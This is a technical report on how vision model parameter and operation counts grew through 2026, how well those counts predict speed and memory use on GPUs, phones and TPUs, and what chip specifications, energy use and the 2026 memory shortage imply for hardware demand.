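Neither survey can measure total demand for GPUs and TPUs, because each counts a model once, whether it runs on a billion phones or only in its designers' laboratory. Desislavov and colleagues call the number of predictions people request "very difficult to estimate" and leave that estimate to future work.

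### Surveys of parameter counts

In Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón compiled parameter counts for 139 systems dating from 1952 to 2021, including language and game-playing systems. Their "eyeball estimate" is that parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months in all domains from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. After that, they found that the doubling time for language models fell to somewhere between three and eight months.

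They also found no jump in model size in 2011 or 2012, when deep learning took off. Vision models had already been growing, and AlexNet roughly continued the trend.

A year later, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to 238 models and fitted trend lines statistically. From 1952 to 2018, the fitted doubling time for model size was 39 months. This is longer than the earlier estimate made by eye, but the fit also covers several decades before 2000. From 2018 to 2022, a single trend line for all domains gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, though the models scatter widely around it and language models drive much of the growth.

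Vision models grew more steadily than language models. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that their size grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2022, doubling about every three years on average. After 2018, vision models grew at what they call a moderate pace, slower than language models, and no vision model had more than 70 billion parameters.

The vision networks in the operation-count survey fit these rates fairly well. From AlexNet to ViT-G/14, parameters grew 30-fold in nine years, a doubling every 22 months. If the comparison ends at EfficientNet-L2 instead, parameters doubled every 30 to 36 months, depending on the date used for that network. Operations in the record-setting networks therefore doubled two to three times as often as parameters.

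Both parameter surveys over-represent large models. Villalobos and colleagues included a model if it had more than 1,000 citations, had historical importance, improved on the best result for a relevant task or ran in an important product. They also kept only the largest model from each paper. Their trend is therefore closer to the trend for record-setting models than to the trend for all models. Epoch AI lists similar problems, including a bias towards academic papers, papers in English and models that researchers built to test how large a model could be.

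### Larger encoders from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, the largest vision networks have mostly been encoders. An encoder turns a picture into vectors that other programs can use for many tasks, instead of only scoring a fixed list of labels. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) lists ViT-e with 4 billion parameters and ViT-22B with 22 billion. ViT-22B is the vision part of PaLM-E and PaLI-X, which work with both pictures and text.

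The next large vision model published after ViT-22B was DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a smaller encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on unlabelled images. Its predecessor, DINOv2, had 1.1 billion.

The training method was part of the difficulty. As the large models trained for longer, their classification kept improving, but their vectors for individual image patches became less useful for marking out objects. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually did worse at that task than it had early in training. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a penalty that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. Before that fix, using more chips to train a larger network of this kind did not reliably produce a better one.

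DINOv3 reports operation counts under two conventions, so they need converting before they can go into a table with those of other models. For ViT-7B, the largest model, it lists 3,550 billion FLOPs at 256 pixels. A hand count using the model's 261 tokens gives 1,775 billion multiply-accumulates (MACs), so the listed figure counts each MAC as two operations. For ConvNeXt-Base, a CNN in the DINOv3 family, it lists 20 billion FLOPs, but a hand count of the layers gives 20 billion MACs, so this figure counts each MAC as one operation. As listed, ConvNeXt-Base needs less than half the operations of the similarly sized ViT-B, which is listed at 47 billion. If each MAC is counted as two operations for both models, ConvNeXt-Base needs 40 billion, only about 15% fewer than ViT-B.

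The encoder in the last row of the table below comes from *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which modelled it on the encoder in Kimi K3, a recent multimodal model.

| Year | Model | Parameters (millions) | MACs per picture (billions) | Picture width and height (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 61 | 0.71 | 224 |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 138 | 15.5 | 224 |
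| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 60 | 11.3 | 224 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32×48d | 829 | 153 | 224 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B7 | 66 | 37 | 600 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 | 480 | 520 | 800 |
| 2021 | EfficientNetV2-L | 119 | 56 | 480 |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 1,843 | 2,635 | about 520 |
| 2023 | ViT-22B | 22,000 | about 5,600 | 224 |
| 2025 | DINOv3 ViT-7B | 6,716 | 1,775 | 256 |
| 2025 | DINOv3 ViT-7B | 6,716 | 7,258 | 512 |
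| 2025 | DINOv3 ViT-H+ | 840 | 225 | 256 |
| 2025 | DINOv3 ViT-L | 300 | 82 | 256 |
| 2026 | Encoder modelled on Kimi K3's | 400 | about 100 | 224 |

The figures for ViT-22B and the 2026 encoder are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of parameters by 256 patches and leaving out the attention term. The image size for ViT-G/14 is inferred from its estimated operation count.

Which model in the table does the most MACs depends on the image size. ViT-22B with images 224 pixels on a side and ViT-7B with images 256 pixels on a side both divide the image into 256 patches, and at those sizes ViT-7B does about a third as many MACs as ViT-22B. At 512 pixels, ViT-7B does more MACs than ViT-22B does at 224.

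Growth in both parameters and MACs has slowed. The 512-pixel version of ViT-7B uses 2.8 times as many MACs as ViT-G/14, which came out four years earlier and takes images of nearly the same size. At that rate, MACs double roughly every three years, compared with every 9 to 11 months before 2021. The largest of these models by parameter count dates from 2023. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, a paper from October 2026, tests 18 vision encoders, and the largest still has 7 billion parameters.

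One likely reason is that making networks larger no longer improves ImageNet accuracy much. Siméoni and colleagues say that this accuracy has plateaued in recent years. Their largest gains are in tasks that need detail at every point of the picture, such as outlining objects and estimating depth.

The trend towards more efficient models has also continued. Siméoni and colleagues used distillation, training smaller networks to reproduce the outputs of ViT-7B. The largest of these, ViT-H+, performs about as well as ViT-7B with an eighth of the parameters and operations. Meta, which developed DINOv3, calls the 7-billion-parameter model "impractical for many downstream applications". The same team released ViT-H+ along with ViT-7B, whereas in 2019 to 2021 a more efficient equivalent often came from a different team a year or two later.

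*UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound images, evaluates four of the distilled DINOv3 networks, with 86 to 307 million parameters, and leaves out ViT-7B. This is only one example, but it fits the view that the largest encoder serves mainly to train the smaller networks that people run.

### Vision inside multimodal models

Many vision encoders now run as part of a multimodal model, in which a much larger language network (the backbone) processes the encoder's vectors together with the text.

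Most of these encoders have stayed small. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the encoders in several openly available families. Qwen3-VL uses one with 300 million parameters in its two smallest models and one with 400 million in the others. All three sizes of Gemma 3 share an encoder with 417 million. InternVL3.5 uses an encoder with 300 million parameters in its smaller models, but one with 6 billion in its two largest, which have 38 and 241 billion parameters in total. Hugging Face's *Multi-label image classification datasets compatible with timm (>= v1.0.31)* lists an encoder with 412 million parameters for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model. Most of these encoders are not much larger than ViT-Large, which dates from 2020.

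The encoder's size is a poor guide to the total work per picture, however, because the backbone has to process the picture's vectors too. One model that Brown and colleagues trained has a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder and a backbone with 3.6 billion parameters, not counting its stored word vectors. A picture 448 pixels on a side becomes 1,024 vectors, and each passes through both parts. Ignoring attention, this takes about 410 billion MACs in the encoder and 3,700 billion in the backbone. The total is not far below the estimate for ViT-22B, even though the encoder has a fiftieth as many parameters as ViT-22B. Models that merge neighbouring patches before the backbone need fewer MACs.

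Brown and colleagues also tested whether the encoder is necessary by training models from scratch on the same pool of data with the same total amount of computation. Models that took patches straight into the backbone, without an encoder, answered questions about pictures less well than models with one. Enlarging the backbone by 0.4 billion parameters to make up for the missing encoder did not close the gap. Models with vision-only parameters in the backbone's first layers did about as well as those with a separate encoder.

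If developers adopt that design, there will be no separate vision network to count, and only the whole model's parameter count will be meaningful. Some developers already leave out the encoder, as in the 2026 models from the Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab that Brown and colleagues cite. Operations per picture can therefore keep growing in the language backbone, which a survey of image classifiers would not cover, even though growth has slowed in standalone vision networks.

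### Models missing from the surveys

These surveys cover only models whose developers published enough information to count parameters and operations. Epoch AI notes that data on commercial systems are harder to find. A company that sells access to a model does not have to disclose its parameters or how it processes images.

Undisclosed models may be larger than ViT-22B, so the published record is only a lower limit on the size of the largest vision network in existence. The slowdown since 2023 may also be partly due to developers disclosing less. The open multimodal families are some evidence against that explanation, because their developers built backbones with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, yet most chose encoders of around 400 million. Developers of closed models face similar costs, but they may have found unpublished uses for larger encoders.

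The surveys could overstate or understate the size and operation count of the typical model, because papers that aim for a record push the average up and papers about networks for phones push it down. The surveys also date a network by its publication, so an old one that is still heavily used, as ResNet-50 may well be, is not counted in later years. Estimating how many chips these networks use in total requires usage and supply data, along with measurements of how fast real hardware runs them.

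## Measurements of how operation counts relate to speed and memory use

A network with twice the operations of another does not always take twice as long to run or need a bigger chip.

### The roofline model

The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular job:

speed limit = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move to or from its memory. If a job does 10 FLOPs per byte and the chip moves 3 trillion bytes per second, the job cannot exceed 30 trillion FLOP/s, however many multipliers the chip has. Doing more FLOPs per byte, which is called having a higher arithmetic intensity, raises this limit in proportion until it reaches the peak speed of the arithmetic units, where it levels off.

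The corner of the roof is at the chip's balance point, which is its peak rate divided by its bandwidth, in FLOPs per byte. NVIDIA calls a job memory limited if its arithmetic intensity is below this point and math limited if it is above. Extra operations slow down a memory-limited job only if they require moving more bytes or are numerous enough to push the job past the balance point.

### ViT-B/16 on data-centre GPUs

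If the chip reads every 16-bit weight of ViT-B/16 once and moves no other data, the arithmetic intensity for one 224-pixel image is 35.1 billion FLOPs divided by 173 million bytes, or 203 FLOPs per byte. For a batch of eight images, the chip still reads the weights only once, so the intensity rises to about 1,620 FLOPs per byte.

The balance points come from NVIDIA's specifications, some of which give peak rates that assume sparsity, a feature that skips weights set to zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA's description of the H100's architecture says sparsity doubles the standard rate. The 1,979 trillion FLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic assumes sparsity, so an ordinary ViT can reach at most half that figure. For a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion FLOP/s, which must also be halved, and up to 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.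 For the newer Rubin GPU, NVIDIA gives the standard rate.

| GPU | Standard 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Balance point (FLOPs per byte) | Shortest time, one picture (microseconds) | Shortest time, eight pictures (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 295 | 52 | 284 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 | 8 | 312 | 22 | 112 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 9.0 | 70 |

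The times are the roofline's lower limits for ViT-B/16, counting only the weights as memory traffic. On the H100, memory bandwidth limits a single picture to at most 69% of the chip's peak operation rate, so a network with the same weights and 45% more operations would have the same lower limit. On Rubin, a single picture is almost exactly at the balance point. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for another Rubin server list a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, which would lower the balance point to 182 and make the operation count the limit. A batch of eight is well above the balance point on all three chips, so the operation count sets its lower limit.

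Activations also add memory traffic. A straightforward program produces about 34.6 million of them per picture in ViT-B/16's transformer layers. Writing each one to HBM and reading it back once, at 16 bits, moves another 138 megabytes. The intensity then falls to 113 FLOPs per byte for one picture and 220 for eight, and no batch size can raise it above 254, so even a large batch would be memory limited on an H100. Good software avoids much of this traffic by fusing steps, which means applying the next step to a value before it leaves the core. The real intensity is therefore somewhere between the estimates with and without activation traffic.

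An average over the whole network also hides large differences between layers. VGG-16's first fully connected layer does slightly fewer FLOPs than a ResNet-50 layer with 3-by-3 filters and 64 channels. But the chip has to fetch 206 megabytes of weights for it, or one byte per FLOP, which takes an H100 at least 61 microseconds. The ResNet-50 layer moves less than a megabyte, including its activations, and takes at least 0.26 microseconds. By the roofline estimate, the layer with fewer operations therefore takes over 200 times as long. The fixed cost of starting each layer would narrow this gap in practice.

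Real jobs run below the roofline limit. Verhelst and colleagues describe two kinds of loss, in which multipliers have no useful work in a given cycle or the program fails to use all the memory bandwidth. For example, a layer with 64 output channels fills only a quarter of the columns in a 256-by-256 grid of multiply-add cells like the first TPU's. The same layer fills half the columns in the 128-by-128 grids of later TPUs, and Verhelst and colleagues say the grid size was changed to make better use of the cells. The roofline also assumes that the chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time. If the chip has to alternate between the two, the total time is the sum of both.

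### Layers with equal operation counts

Operation counts can fail to predict speed even for a single type of layer. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) timed thousands of convolutional layers on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, repeating experiments that Asperti and colleagues had run on a much weaker laptop GPU.

One experiment kept the number of FLOPs constant by enlarging the filters while shrinking the grid. The running time still rose roughly with the square of the filter's width, evidently because the GPU could spread work more easily over many grid positions than over the many weights of a large filter. Layers with 150 channels were an exception. Their running time fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the filters were more than 19 positions wide. Beyond that width, they ran faster than layers with 100 channels, which do less than half as many operations.

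Another experiment added output channels one at a time. The running time barely changed over long stretches and then jumped, for instance at 257, 385 and 513 channels, each one more than a multiple of 128. Because the tiles have a fixed size, a single extra channel probably forces the chip to process another set of tiles that are mostly empty. Layers whose channel count was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20% faster than the rest.

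Asperti and colleagues proposed a formula that corrects the FLOP count for the sizes of the filter and the grid. Barba Roque and Cruz refitted it to the RTX 4090. The refitted formula came within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment, but in most of the others its predictions were much too short. They did not have the original fitting code, so differences in the fitting may explain part of the failure. The jumps in measured time do not depend on the formula, and no smooth function of the operation count could reproduce them.

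### Convolutions and attention

Time per FLOP varies even more between types of layer. In the Swin model that Sreedhar and colleagues tested on an RTX A5000 workstation GPU, convolutions did 89% of the FLOPs in 42% of the time. In SegFormer B2, another transformer that labels every pixel, they did 68% of the FLOPs in 28% of the time on the same GPU. A FLOP outside the convolutions therefore took about 11 times as long as one inside them in Swin, and about 5.5 times as long in SegFormer.

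Four object detectors based on DETR, a design that combines a CNN with a transformer, showed the same pattern. On large images, convolutions accounted for over 80% of the FLOPs but 30 to 40% of the running time.

Convolutions ran faster than their share of the operations suggests because they reuse each weight at many positions and because GPU software has been tuned for them for years. Attention layers ran slower because they do fewer operations per byte and some of their steps cannot start until others finish. Softmax and the rescaling steps do very little arithmetic but read and write whole sets of activations.

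An engineer who relies on operation counts to speed up such a network can choose the wrong layers to work on. Halving the work in Swin's convolutions would remove almost 45% of the FLOPs, but it would cut the network's running time by only 21%, even if the convolutions then took half as long.

Li, Paolieri and Golubchik (2025) made a larger comparison, of 190 ViTs with 102 CNNs on phones, in *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices*. They ran the networks on the phones' CPUs because the phones' GPU software lacked many of the operations that ViTs need. ViTs were consistently slower than CNNs with similar operation counts. For example, one ViT listed at 5.00 billion FLOPs took 1.75 times as long as a CNN listed at 4.95 billion.

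To find out why, Li and colleagues changed the memory and processor speeds separately on a Google Pixel 4. Raising the memory from its lowest to its highest speed made 75% of the ViTs more than 3.4 times faster, but only 28% of the CNNs sped up that much. Raising the processor's clock speed from 0.83 to 2.84 gigahertz helped the ViTs less, with 89% of them speeding up by a factor of less than 1.93, compared with 12% of the CNNs. This is good evidence that memory speed limited the ViTs, because each test changed only one of the two speeds. How much memory would limit the same networks on a data-centre GPU depends on that chip's balance point and the batch size.

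They also found that running time depends slightly on what is in the picture, an effect that no operation count could include. Most ViTs use a nonlinear function called GELU, which the phone's mathematics library calculates in different ways for different inputs. An input of 2 took 2.85 times as long as an input of 1.

Operation counts work better for comparing closely related networks on the same chip. *VGGT-Prime* (2026) compares several versions of a transformer that reconstructs a scene's 3D shape from many views. Ranking them by FLOPs gave broadly the same order as ranking them by running time. The exception was SparseVGGT, which needs fewer FLOPs than FastVGGT but was no faster, because it splits its work into many small GPU programs that each take time to start.

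### Memory use

The parameter count predicts memory use well on some systems and badly on others. Gealy and George (2024), in *Characterizing Parameter Scaling with Quantization for Deployment of CNNs on Real-Time Systems*, ran three CNNs (VGG-11, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50) in several sizes on small embedded computers. The correlation between parameter count and memory use was 0.999 on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 4 with 32-bit numbers, but only 0.391 on the GPU of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier.

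The GPU result came from TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for preparing a trained network to run. TensorRT tries different routines for each layer and keeps the fast ones, even if they need more working memory. Its choices vary from one attempt to the next, so Gealy and George prepared each network 50 times. For some versions of MobileNetV2, the memory needed for activations differed widely between attempts.

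Picture size also affects how models compare on memory use. Li and colleagues found that a small ViT used 14% more memory than a narrow version of ResNet-18 at 224 pixels, and 43% more at 512 pixels. They also report that a version of DETR needed 5.0 gigabytes on a phone for one picture of 512 by 1,333 pixels. A slightly smaller version's 41 million parameters take up only 164 megabytes at 32 bits, so activations and working space must have used most of the 5 gigabytes.

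### Lower precision and smaller models

Quantization means storing a trained network's numbers in fewer bits, commonly 8 instead of 32 or 16, and usually doing the arithmetic in that format too. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the bytes, which doubles the operations per byte. Many chips also do 8-bit arithmetic faster. The H100's listed 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so both the memory and arithmetic limits in its roofline allow twice the speed. The lower limit on ViT-B/16's time to process one picture falls from 52 to 26 microseconds.

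Gealy and George measured the effect of quantizing the three CNNs from 32 to 8 bits on the Jetson's GPU, which processed one picture at a time. On average, quantization cut running time by a factor of 2.7 and memory use by a factor of 4.3, with little overall change in accuracy. The memory reduction is slightly more than the factor of four expected from the number format, probably because TensorRT also used routines that need less working space. The pictures were only 32 pixels on a side, so the gains may differ for larger ones. On the Raspberry Pi, quantization made the networks 3.1 times faster but cut memory use by a factor of only 1.8.

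They also shrank the networks by halving the number of filters in every layer, which leaves about a quarter of the weights and operations. This made the networks 3.2 times faster on the Raspberry Pi, fairly close to the fourfold reduction in operations. On the Jetson's GPU, the networks became only 1.8 times faster, because networks this small already left many of its arithmetic units idle. Memory use on the GPU fell by a factor of 2.8. Quantization was therefore the better choice on that chip, and it did not require retraining the network.

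Li and colleagues had less success with ViTs. They quantized 25 of them on the Pixel 4, using Meta's PyTorch Mobile software. The ViTs became faster on the phone's small, power-saving cores but not on its medium and large ones. The software used separate libraries for 8-bit and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the floating-point library made better use of the larger cores. The problem was therefore in the software rather than in the ViTs or the number format. Another 64 of the 190 ViTs could not run in quantized form because PyTorch Mobile did not support some of their operations.

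On newer data-centre chips, speed depends on the type of 8-bit number used. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for Rubin list peaks of 17,500 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers, 4,000 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 250 trillion for 8-bit whole numbers. A ViT using 8-bit whole numbers could run faster than its 16-bit version on an H100 but about 16 times slower on Rubin.

Using fewer bits per weight saves memory more reliably than it increases speed, and the saving can determine which chip a network fits on. The weights of ViT-22B take 44 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090. At 8 bits they take 22 gigabytes, which fits but leaves little room for activations. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and can hold either version, so even the largest published vision network can run on one data-centre GPU. Training ViT-22B with Adam at 32 bits would take about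 352 gigabytes, excluding activations, which is more than the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU. The number of bits per weight also affects how much damage a single flipped bit can do.

### Rankings on different chips

A benchmark measures one network on one chip with one version of the software, and changing the chip or software can change which network is faster. Gealy and George compared ordinary networks with versions rearranged by NeuralScale, a method that moves filters from late layers to early ones while keeping the parameter count about the same. The early layers have larger grids, so the rearranged networks did 6.4 times as many FLOPs on average. They ran at 41% of the ordinary versions' speed on the Raspberry Pi, 72% on the Jetson's GPU, and 96% on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire.

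Software can have as large an effect. Li and colleagues found that some convolutions in PyTorch Mobile ran 2.2 times faster when the program stored the same activations in a different order. Convolutions in which each filter covers one channel slowed down sharply in PyTorch Mobile whenever the number of channels was a multiple of 32. Google's TensorFlow Lite ran them faster on the same phone, without the slowdowns. A network with channel counts chosen to suit one program could therefore run slowly on the other.

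Simple conversions of running times between chips are also unreliable. *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs* (2026) tested ways of predicting the running times of 180 workloads on 21 devices. Scaling by FLOPS gave poor estimates. Running the workloads on an RTX 5090 with its resources restricted to imitate the weaker chips worked better.

An engineer who can take measurements on a device can still predict running times on it fairly well. Li and colleagues timed 900 artificial ViTs on each of six phones and trained a simple statistical model to predict the time of each type of operation from its size. For the 190 real ViTs, the sums of these predictions had an average error of about 8% in PyTorch Mobile. The error was still below 11% when the model was trained on only 30 artificial ViTs.

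## Chip specifications, supply records and the demand for GPUs and TPUs

The number of chips a job needs depends on four quantities:

chips needed = (operations per input × inputs per second) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that the job reaches. The formula holds only if the model fits in the chip's memory. If it doesn't, the operator has to split the model across several chips, even if the model performs few operations.

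Doubling the operations per picture doubles the number of chips needed only if people process the same number of pictures, on chips with the same speed and utilization.

### Eight cameras on a vehicle

Suppose a vehicle has eight cameras that each take 30 pictures a second, or 240 in total. ViT-B/16 needs 35.1 billion operations per picture at 224 pixels, so running it on every picture takes 8.4 trillion FLOP/s. At 384 pixels it takes 26.6 trillion.

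At 30% utilization, the vehicle needs a chip with a peak rating of 28 trillion FLOP/s for the smaller, 224-pixel pictures and 89 trillion for the larger ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts utilization in training between 20% and 70%, depending on the model and on how the work is divided among chips. If the same range applied here, the smaller pictures could require a peak of 12 to 42 trillion FLOP/s. Utilization could therefore affect the required peak slightly more than picture size does.

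The table keeps the cameras and the 30% utilization fixed and changes only the network.

| Network | Year | FLOPs per picture (billions) | Rate the job requires (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak rating needed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 800 pixels | 2019 | 1,040 | 250 | 830 |
| ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 2020 | 35.1 | 8.4 | 28 |
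| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 2020 | 111 | 26.6 | 89 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B, 512 pixels | 2025 | 14,500 | 3,480 | 11,600 |

One H100, with a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s, could handle any of these networks except ViT-7B, which would need twelve H100s or three of NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs.

The formula usually gives a fraction of a chip, and whether the rest can be used depends on where the chip is. ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels needs about 3% of an H100, so a data centre could serve 35 such vehicles with one GPU. A vehicle that does its own processing needs a whole chip, even if the chip is mostly idle. Its manufacturer can enlarge the network at no extra hardware cost until the chip is full, and then has to install a faster chip or a second one. Demand from data centres rises more smoothly with model size.

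### Growth in chip performance

Chips also became much faster while networks grew. For its 2023 survey, Epoch AI collected the makers' specifications for 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, most of them GPUs and TPUs that researchers had used in well-known experiments. Peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years. Memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, though the uncertainty range for capacity is three to six years.

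Chip makers gained more by using fewer bits per number and adding matrix units such as Tensor Cores. The survey's main estimate, based on only a few chips, is that 16-bit arithmetic on these units is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The average across chips was about 8 times, and the H100 reached 15 times. This is mostly a one-time gain, because a chip already using 16 bits can't make the same switch again, though it can go to 8 or 4 bits if the network stays accurate enough.

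Doubling every 2.3 years gives a 15-fold increase from 2012 to 2021, and the tenfold gain from matrix units and 16-bit numbers raises this to about 150-fold. Two actual GPUs show a similar increase. The GTX 580, the graphics card used to train AlexNet, had a 32-bit peak of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s. The A100, from 2020, has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, nearly 200 times as much.

Over the same nine years, the operations per picture in the most accurate networks grew faster than chips improved. Operations grew 730-fold from AlexNet to EfficientNet-L2, while chips improved 150-fold, so EfficientNet-L2 needs about five times as much chip time per picture on the newer chips as AlexNet did on the older ones. For ViT-G/14, the factor is about 25.

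The operation count of a typical network grew more slowly than chip speed between 2012 and 2021. The median operation count among the surveyed models of 2021 was 30 times AlexNet's, but a 2021 chip could still process about five times as many pictures per second with the median model as a 2012 chip could with AlexNet. EfficientNet-B1 needs no more operations than AlexNet, so by the same calculation a 2021 chip could process 150 times as many pictures per second with it. The real gain is smaller, because EfficientNet's single-channel convolutions leave much of a large GPU idle.

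Chip memory grew more slowly, by a factor of about 4.8 in nine years. AlexNet's parameters take 244 megabytes at 32 bits. EfficientNet-L2's take 960 megabytes at 16 bits, 3.9 times as much, and ViT-G/14's take 3.7 gigabytes, 15 times as much. The parameters of the largest vision models therefore took up a growing share of a chip's memory, but ViT-G/14's still take up only about 5% of an 80-gigabyte A100.

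Later data show no change in the growth rate of 16-bit performance. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* puts it at 36% a year. That figure is for 16-bit performance in general, and Rahman counts the gains from matrix units separately. Epoch AI's current database, *Machine learning hardware*, covers more than 180 accelerators.

### From two graphics cards to a rack of GPUs

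The table below gives the makers' peak rates for dense arithmetic, without the sparsity feature that doubles some advertised figures.

| Chip | Year | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Number format | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (AlexNet's version) | 2010 | 1.6 | 32-bit | 3 | 0.19 |
| First Google TPU | 2015 | 92 | 8-bit whole numbers | 8.6 | 0.034 |
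| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 16-bit | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 16-bit | 80 | 3.35 |
| Ironwood (Google TPU) | 2025 | 2,300 | 16-bit | 192 | 7.4 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2,500 | 16-bit | 288 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 16-bit | 288 | 19.2 to 22 |

The vision network AlexNet was too large to train in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580 GPU, so its designers split it between two.

The ordinary memory chips on Google's first TPU were slow relative to its large grid of multiply-add cells, so a program had to do about 2,700 operations for every byte it fetched to keep all the cells busy. For Rubin, which uses HBM, the figure is around 200.

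From the H100 to Rubin, four years apart, peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose fourfold, memory capacity 3.6-fold and memory bandwidth about sixfold. Extrapolating Epoch AI's 2023 trends would have given increases of 3.3, 2 and 2 times, respectively. Part of the difference arises because Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each join two large pieces of silicon in a single package, which is counted as one chip. Even so, memory bandwidth has recently grown faster than arithmetic speed on these GPUs, whereas it grew more slowly in the 2023 survey.

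Language models are the likely reason. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open language model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, more than any chip in the table can hold. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chips must fetch weights from memory again for each new token. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the chips can generate answers, even when they serve hundreds of users together.

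NVIDIA sells Blackwell Ultra GPUs in racks of 72 that work as one machine with 20.7 terabytes of HBM. ViT-22B, the largest published vision network, fits on a single H100, so vision encoders seem unlikely to be the reason for building such racks.

At the other extreme, Google rates its Edge TPU, a chip for cameras and other small devices, at 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second on about 2 watts. The chip can keep roughly 8 megabytes of weights on board, enough for MobileNetV2's 3.4 megabytes of 8-bit weights. At 30% utilization, running MobileNetV2 for the vehicle's eight cameras would require only an eighth of the Edge TPU's peak rate. ViT-B/16 has 87 megabytes of weights and would need eight of these chips for its arithmetic alone. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a larger module for robots and vehicles, has a listed peak of 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Half of that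 would be enough for ViT-B/16 at either picture size.

### Energy per picture and total energy

Energy use is another way to compare the growth of networks with the progress of chips. Desislavov and colleagues estimated the energy for one prediction by dividing a network's FLOPs by the FLOPs per joule of GPUs from around the network's release date. They used NVIDIA's specifications from 2010 to 2021 and lowered the figures for the newest chips, whose Tensor Cores fall well short of their peak in practice. They left out TPUs for lack of public data.

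For each year's most accurate network, energy per picture still grew exponentially, though more slowly than the operation count. Across all the networks, the trend in energy per picture was almost flat. Desislavov and colleagues conclude that people who wait a year or two for an efficient successor can get steadily better accuracy at nearly constant energy per prediction.

These energies are calculated rather than measured, on the assumptions that a chip draws its full rated power and that energy follows the operation count. The second assumption holds better within one type of network than between types. Errors from these assumptions could easily make the estimate for a single model wrong, but they are less likely to change the nine-year trend from flat to steep, because chips and networks both became so much more efficient. More recent hardware has kept improving, with efficiency doubling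 about every two years at the rate given in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024).

The flat line shows the energy for one prediction, and Desislavov and colleagues warn that total energy can still rise as more devices use AI. They compare this with cars, which became more efficient over two decades while their number grew. They also imagine every person on Earth requesting one prediction per second. With the best vision networks of 2021, each prediction would use somewhat less than the 100 joules the human body uses in a second. But a camera needs far more than one prediction per second. At 10 joules per picture, the vehicle with eight cameras would draw 2.4 kilowatts.

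Total use has since grown a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, about as much as New York state. A single chatbot query used less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds. These figures mostly concern language models, but they fit the argument that total use can depend mainly on the number of requests.

### The memory shortage of 2026

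The clearest sign of strain in the supply chain in 2026 is a shortage of memory chips. The ordinary memory in laptops, phones and cars is DRAM, and DDR5 is the current standard type for computers. HBM is also made of DRAM chips, stacked together. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make over 90% of the world's DRAM, and all three have moved production towards HBM because data-centre owners will pay more for it. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites projections that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Another CSIS analysis, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, gives a range of 50 to 70%.

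Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit (two-gigabyte) DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 eleven months later, or from about $4 to $24 per gigabyte. Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, could not get enough chips even under its existing contracts and was paying 30 to 50% more on the open market.

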